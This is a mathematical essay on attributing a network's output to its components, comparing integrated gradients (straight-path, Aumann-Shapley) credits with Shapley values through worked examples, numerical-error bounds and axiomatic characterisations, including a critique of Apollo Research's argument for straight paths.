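In the quadratic model of a loss, g·a + ½aᵀHa, the cross term goes entirely to whichever component moves later. Start from the intact network and ablate component 1, then component 2. The increases are

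g₁ + ½H₁₁ and g₂ + ½H₂₂ + H₁₂.

Reversing the order moves H₁₂ to component 1, and the straight path gives each component half of it. For the two weights with H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 2, H₁₂ = 1.8 and no slope, the weight deleted first accounts for 1 unit of the added error and the other for 2.8, although the weights are interchangeable. The straight path assigns 1.9 to each. The same rule applies when components are restored, starting from the ablated network, if the quadratic is written in terms of their strengths, as in m₁m₂.

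With more components, each one receives the cross terms it shares with every component ablated before it. In the earlier example of 100 components with single effects of 0.01 and pair interactions of 0.0002, the component ablated first receives 0.01 and the one ablated last receives 0.01 + 99 × 0.0002 = 0.0298. An experimenter who ablated them cumulatively might conclude that the last component mattered about three times as much as the first. On the straight path, each component receives 0.0199.

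For any smooth f, the area formula also limits how far credits can move. Let Mᵢⱼ be the largest absolute value of ∂²f/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ in the cube, and let Aᵢⱼ be the area between the two paths when they are projected onto the plane of mᵢ and mⱼ. Then

|change in Cᵢ| ≤ Σ MᵢⱼAᵢⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

The bound comes from comparing the paths at the same value of mᵢ. A gap between them in mⱼ changes ∂f/∂mᵢ by at most Mᵢⱼ times that gap, and integrating the gaps over mᵢ gives the area Aᵢⱼ. This area is at most 1, or ½ if one of the paths is straight. In the example with 100 components, the bound is 99 × 0.0002 = 0.0198, which equals the difference in credit between the first and last positions.

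The bound can be much larger than the actual disagreement. This happens when the mixed derivative changes sign, because contributions from different parts of the region cancel. It also happens when f has a sharp bend. Rounding the crease of the running example over a narrow band makes f smooth, but as the band narrows, the largest curvature and the bound grow without limit, while the actual disagreement never exceeds 1.

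The limits on area also assume that no path lowers a strength. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives an example of a path that circles the edge of the square n times before following the diagonal. For the product of two variables, the credits become ½ + n and ½ − n. They still sum to 1, but each loop adds the square's area to one credit and subtracts it from the other.

### Path choice and the number of steps

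Approximating the integral with finitely many gradients introduces a different kind of error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on this error for a sum that uses the gradient at the start of each step. The bound is half the sum, over all steps, of the squared step length times the integrand's rate of change. With m equal steps, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

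The credits for the AND show the two effects separately. Here the sum uses the gradient at the end of each step.

| Path | 10 steps | 100 steps | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₂ = m₁ | 0.550 and 0.550 | 0.505 and 0.505 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| m₂ = m₁² | 0.385 and 0.770 | 0.338 and 0.677 | 0.333 and 0.667 |

Using more integration steps brings each row of the table closer to its own integral but does not bring the rows closer together. Credits for one-at-a-time paths have no integration error when computed from ablation runs, yet they disagree more than either row does.

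Some techniques reduce the numerical error without changing the path. *Riemann Sum Optimization* chooses sample points that minimise a bound on this error. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) eliminates the error for piecewise-linear networks by splitting the straight path into segments on which the gradient is constant. The running example has two such segments, which meet at t = 1/3. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that a smoother activation function needs fewer sample points in a one-layer network. But if smoothing barely changes the network's corner values, it also barely changes the gap between the two restoration orders.

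Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using 20 to 300 steps to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommend checking that the credits add up to the change in output, and using more steps if they do not. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any discrepancy equals the numerical error of the integral summed over all features. Every path passes this check once the steps are fine enough, so the check cannot be used to choose between paths.

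Checking only the sum of the credits can miss numerical errors. For f = m₁² − m₂², one step at the intact end gives credits of 2 and −2. The correct credits are 1 and −1 on every path, but both pairs add up to the correct total of 0. Tracking each credit separately as the number of steps increases avoids this problem. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for the contributions of individual routes through an image network, comparing them with their values at 512 steps. With 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

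Differences that remain after the credits have converged come from the path. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that such a difference is not necessarily an error, because completeness alone does not determine the shares. It is an error only relative to a path that someone has a reason to prefer. For a pair of components, an experimenter can measure the disagreement between the two restoration orders with four runs of the model and no gradients.

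## How do the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values divide a shared effect?

When two restoration orders give a component different credits, an experimenter can average the credits over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, or restore all the components together in proportion, which gives the Aumann-Shapley value. Both values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn jointly.

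Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953. Here the players are components, and a group S of them earns f(S), the output of the network with the components in S intact and all others ablated. There are n! orders in which to restore n components. If P is the set restored before component i in a given order, then

Shᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P)], summed over all n! orders.

Many orders share the same P. For a set S with s members, s!(n − s − 1)! orders restore exactly S before component i, so

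Shᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all sets S that exclude i.

Each order traces a path along the edges of the cube of strengths, so the Shapley value averages n! path attributions. Its credits sum to the joint effect because the credits on every path do.

In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the idea to games with so many players that no single one matters. Applied to components, their value is

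ASᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂mᵢ at (t, …, t)) dt.

The Aumann-Shapley value assigns credit along the cube's diagonal, so it is the same as integrated gradients. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) treat both the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values as ways of dividing any change in a function among its variables. They call the average over orders the Shapley-Shubik method when the variables are continuous, as component strengths are.

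### Shares of an interaction term

The Shapley value has a simple form in terms of the interactions I(T) defined earlier. Suppose an experimenter ablates the components one at a time in a random order. The term I(T) enters the total loss when the last member of T goes, and each member of T is equally likely to be last. Each therefore receives an equal share on average:

Shᵢ = Σ I(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

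A component's Shapley value is its single effect, plus half of each pair interaction it takes part in, plus a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Restoring components instead of ablating them gives the same value, because reversing an order doesn't change the size of each component's change in output. For an AND of ten components, the terms measured from the intact network give each component 1 − 9/2 + 36/3 − …, which comes to 1/10. The only nonzero term measured from the ablated network is the ten-way interaction, which also gives each component 1/10.

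The Aumann-Shapley value also depends on how the interaction grows inside the cube. For the product m₁ᵃm₂ᵇ, the derivative with respect to m₁ is a·tᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ on the diagonal, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives m₁ a share of a/(a + b). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* derives the general rule that each variable's share of a monomial is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

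| f | Shapley | Aumann-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| m₁m₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| m₁²m₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| m₁¹⁰⁰m₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 100/101 and 1/101 |

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes attribution as assigning Taylor terms to features. A term in one feature goes entirely to that feature, and a term in several features is divided among only those features. The Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values both follow this rule for expansions around the ablated network, so they can differ only in the proportions in which they divide the shared terms.

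*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* uses the exponent of 100 to argue that an equal split is naive. The argument is somewhat convincing when the exponent counts how many times a network uses a component. An attention head scores each token by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and uses the scores to weight a third vector, the value. Without the softmax, if component 1 supplies both the query and the key while component 2 supplies the value, the head's output is proportional to m₁²m₂. Component 1 is used twice, so giving it twice the credit seems reasonable. But ablating either component still removes the whole output, and the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley methods would both give equal shares if the experimenter recorded component 1's strength as s = m₁².

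### When the two values agree

Suppose f is multilinear, meaning that each term is a constant times a product of distinct strengths, such as 4m₁m₃m₅. The Aumann-Shapley value splits such a term equally among its members by the exponent rule, because every exponent is 1. The Shapley value also splits it equally, because the term contributes only when all its members are intact and each is equally likely to be restored last. Both methods are additive over terms, so they give the same attributions for f.

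The two values still agree when functions of single strengths, h₁(m₁) + … + hₙ(mₙ), are added to a multilinear function, because the credits from the added functions are the same on every path. The two values also agree for quadratic functions, since terms such as m₁² involve one component and terms such as m₁m₂ are multilinear. In the earlier example with 100 components, the straight-path credit of 0.0199 is therefore also each component's Shapley value.

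*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* proves the quadratic case differently, by pairing each order with its reverse. In each order, the later of any two components receives their whole cross term. Reversing the order swaps which one is later, so each receives half on average, as on the diagonal. Averaging over a single order and its reverse therefore gives exact Shapley values for a quadratic f.

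Sun and Sundararajan prove a converse, that the two values coincide for changes between every pair of points only if f is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single variables. Other functions can still give equal values for a particular pair of endpoints. For example, with f = m₁²m₂², both values assign 1/2 to each component between the fully ablated and intact networks. If component 2 starts at half strength instead, component 1 receives 0.625 under Shapley and 0.708 under Aumann-Shapley.

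### The running example

For f = min(1, m₁ + 2m₂), the two restoration orders give credits of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the Shapley value is their average, (1/2, 1/2). The Aumann-Shapley value, computed earlier along the diagonal, is (1/3, 2/3).

| Ceiling | Joint effect | Shapley | Aumann-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 2/3 and 4/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

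The Aumann-Shapley credits have a ratio of 1:2 at both ceilings, because the components supply signal in that ratio until the output reaches the ceiling. The Shapley credits depend only on which whole components are enough to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, either component is enough alone, so full ablations don't distinguish them and they get equal credit. With a ceiling of 2, component 2 is enough alone but component 1 isn't, so the ratio is 1:3.

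The fact that component 2 could have supplied twice the signal needed is irrelevant to deciding which whole heads to delete, but it may well matter for working out where the signal at the ceiling came from. Ward and colleagues compare the first kind of problem to a sports team, where adding half a player makes no sense. A head scaled to 0.4 is only slightly less artificial than half a player, although the network does return an output for it.

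Shapley credits also depend on how the experimenter divides the network into components. Suppose component 2 is really two heads, each supplying 1 unit. Counting them separately gives three components, each of which can reach the ceiling alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The two heads together now receive 2/3, up from 1/2, though the network hasn't changed. Their combined Aumann-Shapley credit is 2/3 whether they are counted as one component or two. This is a serious practical difference for studies that can count an MLP as one component or as thousands of neurons.

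### Shapley as a diagonal integral

Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the Shapley value is itself an integral along a diagonal, but of a different function. His multilinear extension of f is

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ f(S) · ∏ pᵢ · ∏ (1 − pⱼ),

where the sum runs over all sets S, the first product over components i in S, and the second over components j outside it. As *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, pᵢ is the probability that player i joins. F is therefore the expected output when an experimenter switches each component fully on with probability pᵢ and fully off otherwise, independently of the rest.

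F equals f at every corner, so the two functions have the same Shapley values. F is also multilinear, so its Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values agree. Hence

Shᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂pᵢ at (t, …, t)) dt.

The derivative in this formula is the expected effect of restoring component i when every other component is on with probability t:

Σ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) traces the proof to a standard integral. The integral of tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the weight in Shapley's formula.

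In the running example, F is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, the OR function, so applying integrated gradients to F gives the Shapley value of min(1, m₁ + 2m₂). Halfway along the diagonal, f is 1 because two heads at half strength supply 1.5 units, but F is 3/4 because when each head is on half the time, both are off in a quarter of the runs.

The integral also shows which networks the credit comes from. For an OR of ten components, the derivative is (1 − t)⁹, and 89 per cent of each component's Shapley value comes from values of t below 0.2. The credit therefore depends mostly on networks in which nearly the whole group is missing, a state the model has probably never been in unless its training included random masks.

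### Aumann-Shapley as a limit of Shapley

In the running example, splitting component 2 into two heads changed the Shapley division to the Aumann-Shapley one. More generally, one can cut every component into k identical slices, each with 1/k of its strength, compute Shapley values for all the slices, and add up the values for each component. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, call the slices micro-players and prove that these totals converge to the Aumann-Shapley value as k grows, if the function has continuous derivatives.

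Their proof restores all the slices in a random order. Once a fraction t of them has been restored, each component's own restored fraction is usually close to t. The probability that a given component's fraction differs from the overall fraction by ε or more at any point is at most 2exp(−2kε²), which vanishes as k grows. The random path therefore converges to the diagonal, and because the derivatives are continuous, their values along the path converge to their values on the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan sketched the same idea in 2011, using random walks on an increasingly fine grid.

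Owen's formula shows how fast the convergence is. If each slice is on with probability p, a component's strength is an average of k coin tosses, with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. For m₁²m₂, the expected output is then

[p₁² + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] · p₂,

and integrating its derivatives along the diagonal gives component 1 a share of 2/3 − 1/(6k). The share is 1/2 with whole components, 0.65 with ten slices each, and 2/3 in the limit.

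The running example has a kink, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the limit is still (1/3, 2/3) because the diagonal crosses the kink only once. Component 1's share doesn't approach its limit steadily, though. It is 1/2 with one slice, 1/3 with two and 0.35 with three.

Belahcen and Mussard use a product of this kind, x₁x₂², to argue that equal splitting has an irreducible bias. They call the 1/3 and 2/3 split the ground truth, but it is correct only if the diagonal path has already been chosen. Their experiments compare the methods on input features. On a credit dataset, switching from equal splits to sliced Shapley values changed the ranking of features for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3 per cent). For one pair of heart patients, the switch changed cholesterol's share of a three-way interaction from +0.0034 to −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard describe the positive sign as an error, but no independent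 measurement shows which sign is right.

One of their tests has an outside criterion. They turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing pixels in order of credit, and measured how quickly the classifier's probability of a 7 rose. The choice of method made little difference on this one image pair, where the area under the probability curve was 0.8928 for sliced Shapley values and 0.8916 for equal splits.

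### What each value costs

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of components, which is infeasible even for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the components. Each order gives one measurement for every component and takes about n runs for n components, so 100 orders of the 144 heads take roughly 14,400 runs.

Shᵢ can also be estimated by sampling from Owen's integral. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes drawing t at random, switching each of the other components on with probability t, and recording the difference between the output with component i and the output without it. The average difference over many draws estimates Shᵢ. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) bases its method on the same integral.

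A third approach, used by SHAP, fits the credits by weighted least squares to the outputs under many masks. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that this estimator has a small bias but much lower variance than an unbiased version. It also reports that sampling each mask together with its complement sped up convergence roughly tenfold. Pairing may help because, in the quadratic case, averaging over an order and its reverse cancels all the noise from pair interactions.

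In the running example, a single order gives component 1 a credit of either 0 or 1. Averaging over 100 independent orders estimates its Shapley value with a standard error of 0.05, and reducing this to 0.01 takes 2,500 orders. Averaging the credits from one order and its reverse gives exactly 1/2.

The Aumann-Shapley value usually needs no more than a few hundred gradient evaluations. To attribute an image classifier's output to 400 patches, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, used 40,000 samples for KernelSHAP, a least-squares method, and 100 steps for integrated gradients. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, KernelSHAP needed more than a hundred times as much compute as integrated gradients. The gap widens with more components, because the number of gradient evaluations need not grow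 with the number of components.

Integrated gradients takes little compute, and it estimates the Shapley value well if f is close to a multilinear function plus functions of single strengths. Otherwise the two values differ because they use different paths, and taking more gradient steps won't remove that difference.

### An early comparison

In 2020, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik compared the two values on a toy problem with two input features. They drew 600 points from two elongated clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and assigned each point a class with a probability that changed from one cluster to the other. They trained an ensemble of randomised decision trees and attributed its predictions for 20 points along the line between the clusters. For the straight path, they used Generalized Integrated Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients to decision trees.

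When Ward and colleagues trained the model on the clusters alone, both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit. They then retrained it with 25, 100 and 200 extra points scattered evenly over the square, still using only the original 600 as reference points for the attributions. The Shapley credit for feature 1 rose to more than twice that for feature 2 with 100 extra points, and to about six times with 200. The straight-path credits changed much less.

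The Shapley value evaluates the model at inputs such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are far from either cluster, where the model had little data. Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight path is usually more robust when a model is uncertain, because it stays closer to the data. They add that neither method is better in general, and that Shapley is the right choice when switching whole features is meaningful.

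Their formula for the class probabilities supports a different reading of the result. The true probability of the second class is almost 1 at (1, 0) and almost 0 at (0, 1). For a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the Shapley value of the true function would therefore give feature 1 nearly all the credit, while the straight path would divide it almost equally. The Shapley credits moved towards those of the true function because the model learned the probabilities at the empty corners from the extra points. The straight-path credits were stable because the straight path does not pass through those corners. The experiment used two features and no neural network, so it is weak evidence about which behaviour to expect when the variables are component strengths.

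### Cancellation inside one score

A component can interact in opposite ways with different partners, and a single credit adds these interactions together. Consider

f = m₁m₂ + (m₁ + m₃ − m₁m₃),

in which component 1 forms an AND with component 2 and an OR with component 3. Its single effect is 1, and its interactions are −1 with component 2 and +1 with component 3. Half of each goes to component 1, so they cancel and leave a Shapley value of 1. The Aumann-Shapley value is also 1, because f is multilinear. A component that added 1 to the output independently would have the same score. Yet the effect of ablating component 1 is 0 when component 2 is already missing and 2 when component 3 is.

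Chang and colleagues raise a related objection to the Shapley value. They rewrite a component's Shapley value as the effect of restoring that component to the fully ablated network, plus a weighted sum of second differences between it and each other component. They call these second differences interactions, so redundancy is a negative interaction in their terms but a positive one in the terms used so far. Redundancy therefore lowers a component's score, and they argue that this can undervalue important components.

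One of their examples is

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where each variable is 0 or 1. Player 8 can supply 7 alone and player 4 can supply only 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Player 8 loses credit because three others can almost replace it. Chang and colleagues propose keeping the positive second differences and replacing the negative ones with zero, a rule they call Aggregated Positive Interactions. It gives players 8 and 4 credits of 7 and 4.

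The Aumann-Shapley value also gives them 7 and 4, and it still satisfies completeness, because 7x₈ and 4x₄ are the largest entries all along the diagonal. But it gives players 5, 6 and 7 nothing, although each could supply 6 of the 7 units. The diagonal does not always help. In 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), where σ is the sigmoid function, which levels off at 1, player 1 receives less than player 3 under both values (2.51 against 3.73 for Shapley, and 2.69 against 3.72 for Aumann-Shapley).

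Chang and colleagues also tested their rule on image classifiers and on a BERT language model trained to judge film reviews. In a negative review, the Shapley estimate highlighted only "hardly be", while the new rule highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer phrase is easier to read, but that doesn't show that the model used those words. On the image tests, KernelSHAP sometimes scored better than the new rule. Chang and colleagues also caution that discarding negative interactions could mislead in problems where a fall in the output is meaningful.

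A defender of the Shapley value can reply that a low score for a replaceable component is correct if the goal is to divide the output that the network produced. An experimenter who wants to know what a component could do alone can measure that directly by restoring it to the ablated network. The proposed rule comes close to making the same measurement. In the example with eight players, every second difference is zero or negative, so each player receives what it can supply alone. These credits add up to 32 for an output of 11, and every extra copy of a redundant component would raise the total.

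Some of the undervaluation comes from the output scale, as in the earlier example of logits and probabilities. In the sigmoid example, the inputs to the two sigmoids are additive, and on that scale player 1 contributes 7 and player 3 contributes 2.

Another weakness of the proposed correction is that its credits depend on whether it is applied to the output or to the output lost through ablation. For an OR of two components, keeping only positive second differences of the output gives credits of (1, 1). Applying the same rule to the lost output gives (1/2, 1/2), because redundancy then has a positive second difference. For an AND, the two results are swapped. The Shapley value is the same either way.

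None of these replies recovers the information lost in the example with components 1, 2 and 3, because a single number per component cannot show that component 1's effect ranges from 0 to 2. A defender can accept this and report the positive and negative parts separately, which still add up to the total, or list the largest pair interactions next to the credits. For component 1, that list would have two entries, −1 and +1, each labeled with the other component involved.

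## Do any axioms single out the straight path?

The Shapley value and the straight path can give different credits for the same network, though both sets of credits sum to the joint effect. One way to choose between them is to list axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have, and prove that only one method satisfies them all. Several papers offer such a proof for the straight path, but each relies on an assumption that is questionable when the variables are component strengths.

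### The basic axioms

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dummy | A component whose strength never affects f receives no credit. |
| Linearity | The credits for αf + βg are α times the credits for f plus β times the credits for g. |
| Completeness | The credits sum to the joint effect. |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If raising a strength never lowers f, no credit is negative. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two strengths never changes f, and the two start at the same value and end at the same value, their credits are equal. |
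| Affine scale invariance | Changing the unit or the zero point of a strength changes no credit. |

Many papers add implementation invariance, which requires credits to depend only on the function f, not on how a network computes it. Any method that works from f alone satisfies this axiom. Heads in two models with identical outputs can still receive different credits, because ablating those heads may produce different functions f.

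Economists first studied most of these axioms as rules for cost sharing, in which a method divides the total cost of meeting several customers' demands among them. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves that methods satisfying linearity and dummy are sums of path methods. An earlier working paper by Friedman describes the sum as a weighted average over possibly infinitely many monotone paths, along which no variable ever reverses direction. The theorem therefore allows the straight path, any single restoration order, the Shapley average over all orders, and many other mixtures.

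Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions don't hold for networks, since restoring a component that suppresses the right answer lowers the output. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless cited the theorem to support their claim that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that the claim is false if "path methods" means averages of monotone paths. The looping path described earlier satisfies all four axioms, but a single loop gives one component of m₁m₂ a credit of −½, which no average of monotone paths can produce.

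The theorem holds if non-decreasing positivity is added as an axiom. A smooth f has bounded slopes on the cube, so adding a steep enough linear function gives a non-decreasing sum. Friedman's theorem applies to that sum, and by linearity we can then subtract the linear function's credits. The extra axiom is plausible for components, because a negative credit would be hard to interpret if restoring parts of a model never lowers its output.

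### What symmetry adds

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry, which requires equal credit for two components when swapping them leaves the function unchanged. The AND function, m₁m₂, illustrates the idea of the proof. Component 1's credit is the area under the path, so a path that stays below the diagonal gives the two components unequal credits. A path that dips below the diagonal and later rises above it might still divide m₁m₂ equally, so the proof uses a product that changes only during one of those stretches.

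In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that this argument covers only variables with matching endpoints. If one variable goes from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 3, symmetry doesn't constrain the path. The serial cost method, which Friedman also derives from a path, is a natural example of a symmetric method that doesn't follow the straight line. It raises all demands at the same rate and stops each one at its final level, so its path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) runs through (1, 1). For x₁x₂ it gives credits of ½ and 2½, whereas the straight line gives 1½ to each.

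Lerma and Lucas construct their own counterexample by adding to the straight line a quadratic term that vanishes when the endpoints match. They describe the resulting paths as monotone, but some are not. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first coordinate is 4t² − 3t, which falls to about −0.56 before rising to 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives a version that is always monotone, in which a variable that changes by d has covered a fraction t^(d²) of its change by time t. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would not abandon straight lines without justification.

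In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients, which follows the straight path, is the only method that uses a single monotone path and satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. An affine rescaling turns any variable that changes into one that runs from 0 to 1. Every path must therefore be a rescaled copy of the path across the unit cube, and symmetry forces that path to be the diagonal.

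For full ablation, symmetry alone singles out the diagonal path without this repair, because every strength runs from 0 to 1 and so every pair of components has matching endpoints. The 2017 claim is therefore correct for full ablation if the method uses one monotone path, chosen without reference to f. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) notes that other paths may satisfy symmetry for a given function.

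Only the restriction to a single path excludes the Shapley value, which satisfies all six axioms in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight path gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. They called a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They objected to the computation the Shapley value requires and to its use of unfamiliar inputs. These are good practical reasons for using a single path, but they don't bear on how credit should be divided.

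### Functions for which the axioms suffice

Sun and Sundararajan proved in 2011 that exactly one method satisfies a similar list of axioms when f is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single variables. The axioms are dummy, additivity, affine scale invariance, a positivity condition for each variable, and anonymity, which means that relabelling the variables doesn't change their credits.

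On a multilinear function, every monotone path gives the same credits as a weighted average over restoration orders. For m₁m₂, the path m₂ = m₁² gives the same credits as restoring component 1 last with probability 1/3 and first with probability 2/3. Affine scale invariance makes the weights the same for all endpoints, and anonymity makes all orders equally likely, which gives the Shapley value.

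The two-component chain with recomputed outputs, m₁ + m₁m₂, belongs to this class, and its credits are 1½ and ½. A transformer's output generally doesn't belong, because softmax, normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear in the strengths. Outside the class, the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values both satisfy the axioms but differ for some endpoints, so the axioms allow more than one division. The 2011 result identifies a unique division only where the straight path and the Shapley value agree.

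### Axioms that exclude the Shapley value

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise integrated gradients without assuming a single path. Each of these results must therefore include a condition that the Shapley value violates.

One such condition is proportionality. If f depends only on the total of several amounts, each variable's credit must be proportional to the amount it supplies. In the running example, min(1, m₁ + 2m₂), the components supply 1 and 2 units, so their credits must be 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

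Combined with linearity, this condition also determines credits for functions that don't depend on a single total. For example,

m₁²m₂ = [(2m₁ + m₂)³ − 2(m₁ + m₂)³ − 6m₁³ + m₂³]/6.

Component 1 supplies two thirds of the total in (2m₁ + m₂)³, so it receives 18 of the 27 units. It receives 4 of the 8 units in (m₁ + m₂)³ and all of m₁³. Its credit for m₁²m₂ is therefore (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3, the same share that the exponent rule gives.

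Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality appears more sensible for costs than for neural networks. Investors who all contribute dollars can be compared in a common unit. Two heads that write the same signal in the same direction of the residual stream can be too, so it is reasonable to divide credit between them in proportion to how much signal each writes. But a head that moves information and an MLP that transforms it contribute different things, and the linearity axiom extends the proportional rule to them too.

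Another result uses symmetric monotonicity. This axiom says that if f is never more sensitive to component i than g is to component j, and both strengths run from 0 to 1, then i's credit in f must not exceed j's credit in g. For f = m₁³ and g = 3m₁²m₂, the derivative of f with respect to m₁ and the derivative of g with respect to m₂ are both 3m₁², so the two credits must be equal. By completeness and dummy, component 1 receives 1 in f, so component 2 must receive 1 in g. The straight path gives component 2 this credit, but the Shapley value gives it 1½.

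This condition assumes more than it appears to. In f, component 1 accumulates credit as its own strength rises. Component 2 does the same in g, but the derivative there depends on component 1's strength. The two credits can match only if component 1's strength behaves, on average, as though it were rising in step with component 2's. Someone who doubts that the components' strengths should rise together has no reason to accept the axiom.

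The remaining result assumes that each variable's share of a monomial is proportional to its exponent, and that the credits for successive Taylor approximations converge to the credits for f. The exponent rule is what distinguishes the straight path from the Shapley value, so this result cannot justify preferring one to the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

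### What counts as half-ablated?

All these results assume a given scale for each strength, but squaring one strength changed the credits for the AND. In practice, an experimenter who gradually zero-ablates a head can multiply its output by s, or multiply both its value and output matrices by s, which multiplies its output by s².

Suppose component 2 of the running example uses the squared scale, so that m₂ = s². If m₁ and s rise together, the output reaches the ceiling when s + 2s² = 1. This happens at s = ½, and each component gets a credit of ½. Using the squared scale for component 1 instead gives components 1 and 2 credits of about 0.17 and 0.83.

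Using the squared scale for both components restores the credits of 1/3 and 2/3, because (s², s²) traces the same diagonal as (s, s). If the components start at different strengths, changing the scale can change the credits even when both components share it. For the AND, if component 2 starts at half strength, component 1's credit is 0.75 on the original scale and about 0.82 on the squared one.

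Affine scale invariance doesn't resolve this, because squaring is not an affine change. Symmetry doesn't resolve it either, because it depends on the scale. Swapping the variables leaves m₁m₂ unchanged, but writing m₂ as s² turns the same network into m₁s², which is not symmetric. An axiom requiring credits to stay the same under every increasing change of scale would exclude the straight path and allow the Shapley value, which Sun and Sundararajan note has this property.

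A natural convention is to move the component's output in proportion to its strength m, so that half strength lies midway between the intact output and the replacement. This works well for stored outputs, but if later components recompute their outputs, a straight path in the strengths may not be straight in the activations. In the chain m₁ + m₁m₂, for example, setting both strengths to t makes the first component contribute t and the second t².

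### Directions in a hidden layer

Apollo Research's *Interpretability* defends integrated gradients with a different argument. The post explains why Apollo, an AI safety organisation, used the method in its Local Interaction Basis project. To find modules, the project represented each layer by a chosen set of directions and measured how strongly directions in neighbouring layers interact. The calculation attributes a feature in one layer to the features in an earlier layer, along a straight line from a baseline activation to the actual one.

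The post adds a requirement about coordinates to the axioms of implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. An activation is a vector, and any set of perpendicular axes can describe it. Apollo Research argues that hidden layers have no obviously privileged axes. If one axis points from the baseline to the activation, it should receive all the credit, because the activation differs from the baseline only along that axis.

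The proof sketch starts from Friedman's averages of monotone paths and tests them on a particular function. With one perpendicular direction, let u be the distance travelled towards the activation and v the distance from the straight line. The test function is u·exp(−zv²), where z is a positive constant. Integrating by parts, with v = 0 at both ends, gives the credit for v as

∫ (1 − exp(−zv²)) du.

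This credit is zero on the straight line and positive on any other monotone path, because part of such a path lies off the line and the path always moves forward in u. Positive credits can't cancel in an average, so the argument also excludes the Shapley value. For an activation of (1, 1), a zero baseline and z = 1, either one-at-a-time path gives about 14 per cent of the output to the perpendicular direction, and so does their average.

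The calculation is correct, but like the 2017 argument it assumes that the four other axioms guarantee monotone paths, which they don't. Adding non-decreasing positivity would fill this gap. The sketch also assumes that a method follows the same curve through activation space whichever axes describe it, whereas the Shapley method's paths normally depend on the axes. When one axis points along the activation, only that coordinate changes, so it gets all the credit in every restoration order. The Shapley value therefore meets the requirement as Apollo Research words it.

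If rotating the axes must not change the path, we can show without a test function that a monotone path must be straight. When one axis is aligned with the activation, a monotone path can't move in any perpendicular direction, so it is straight, and it stays straight when the axes are rotated back.

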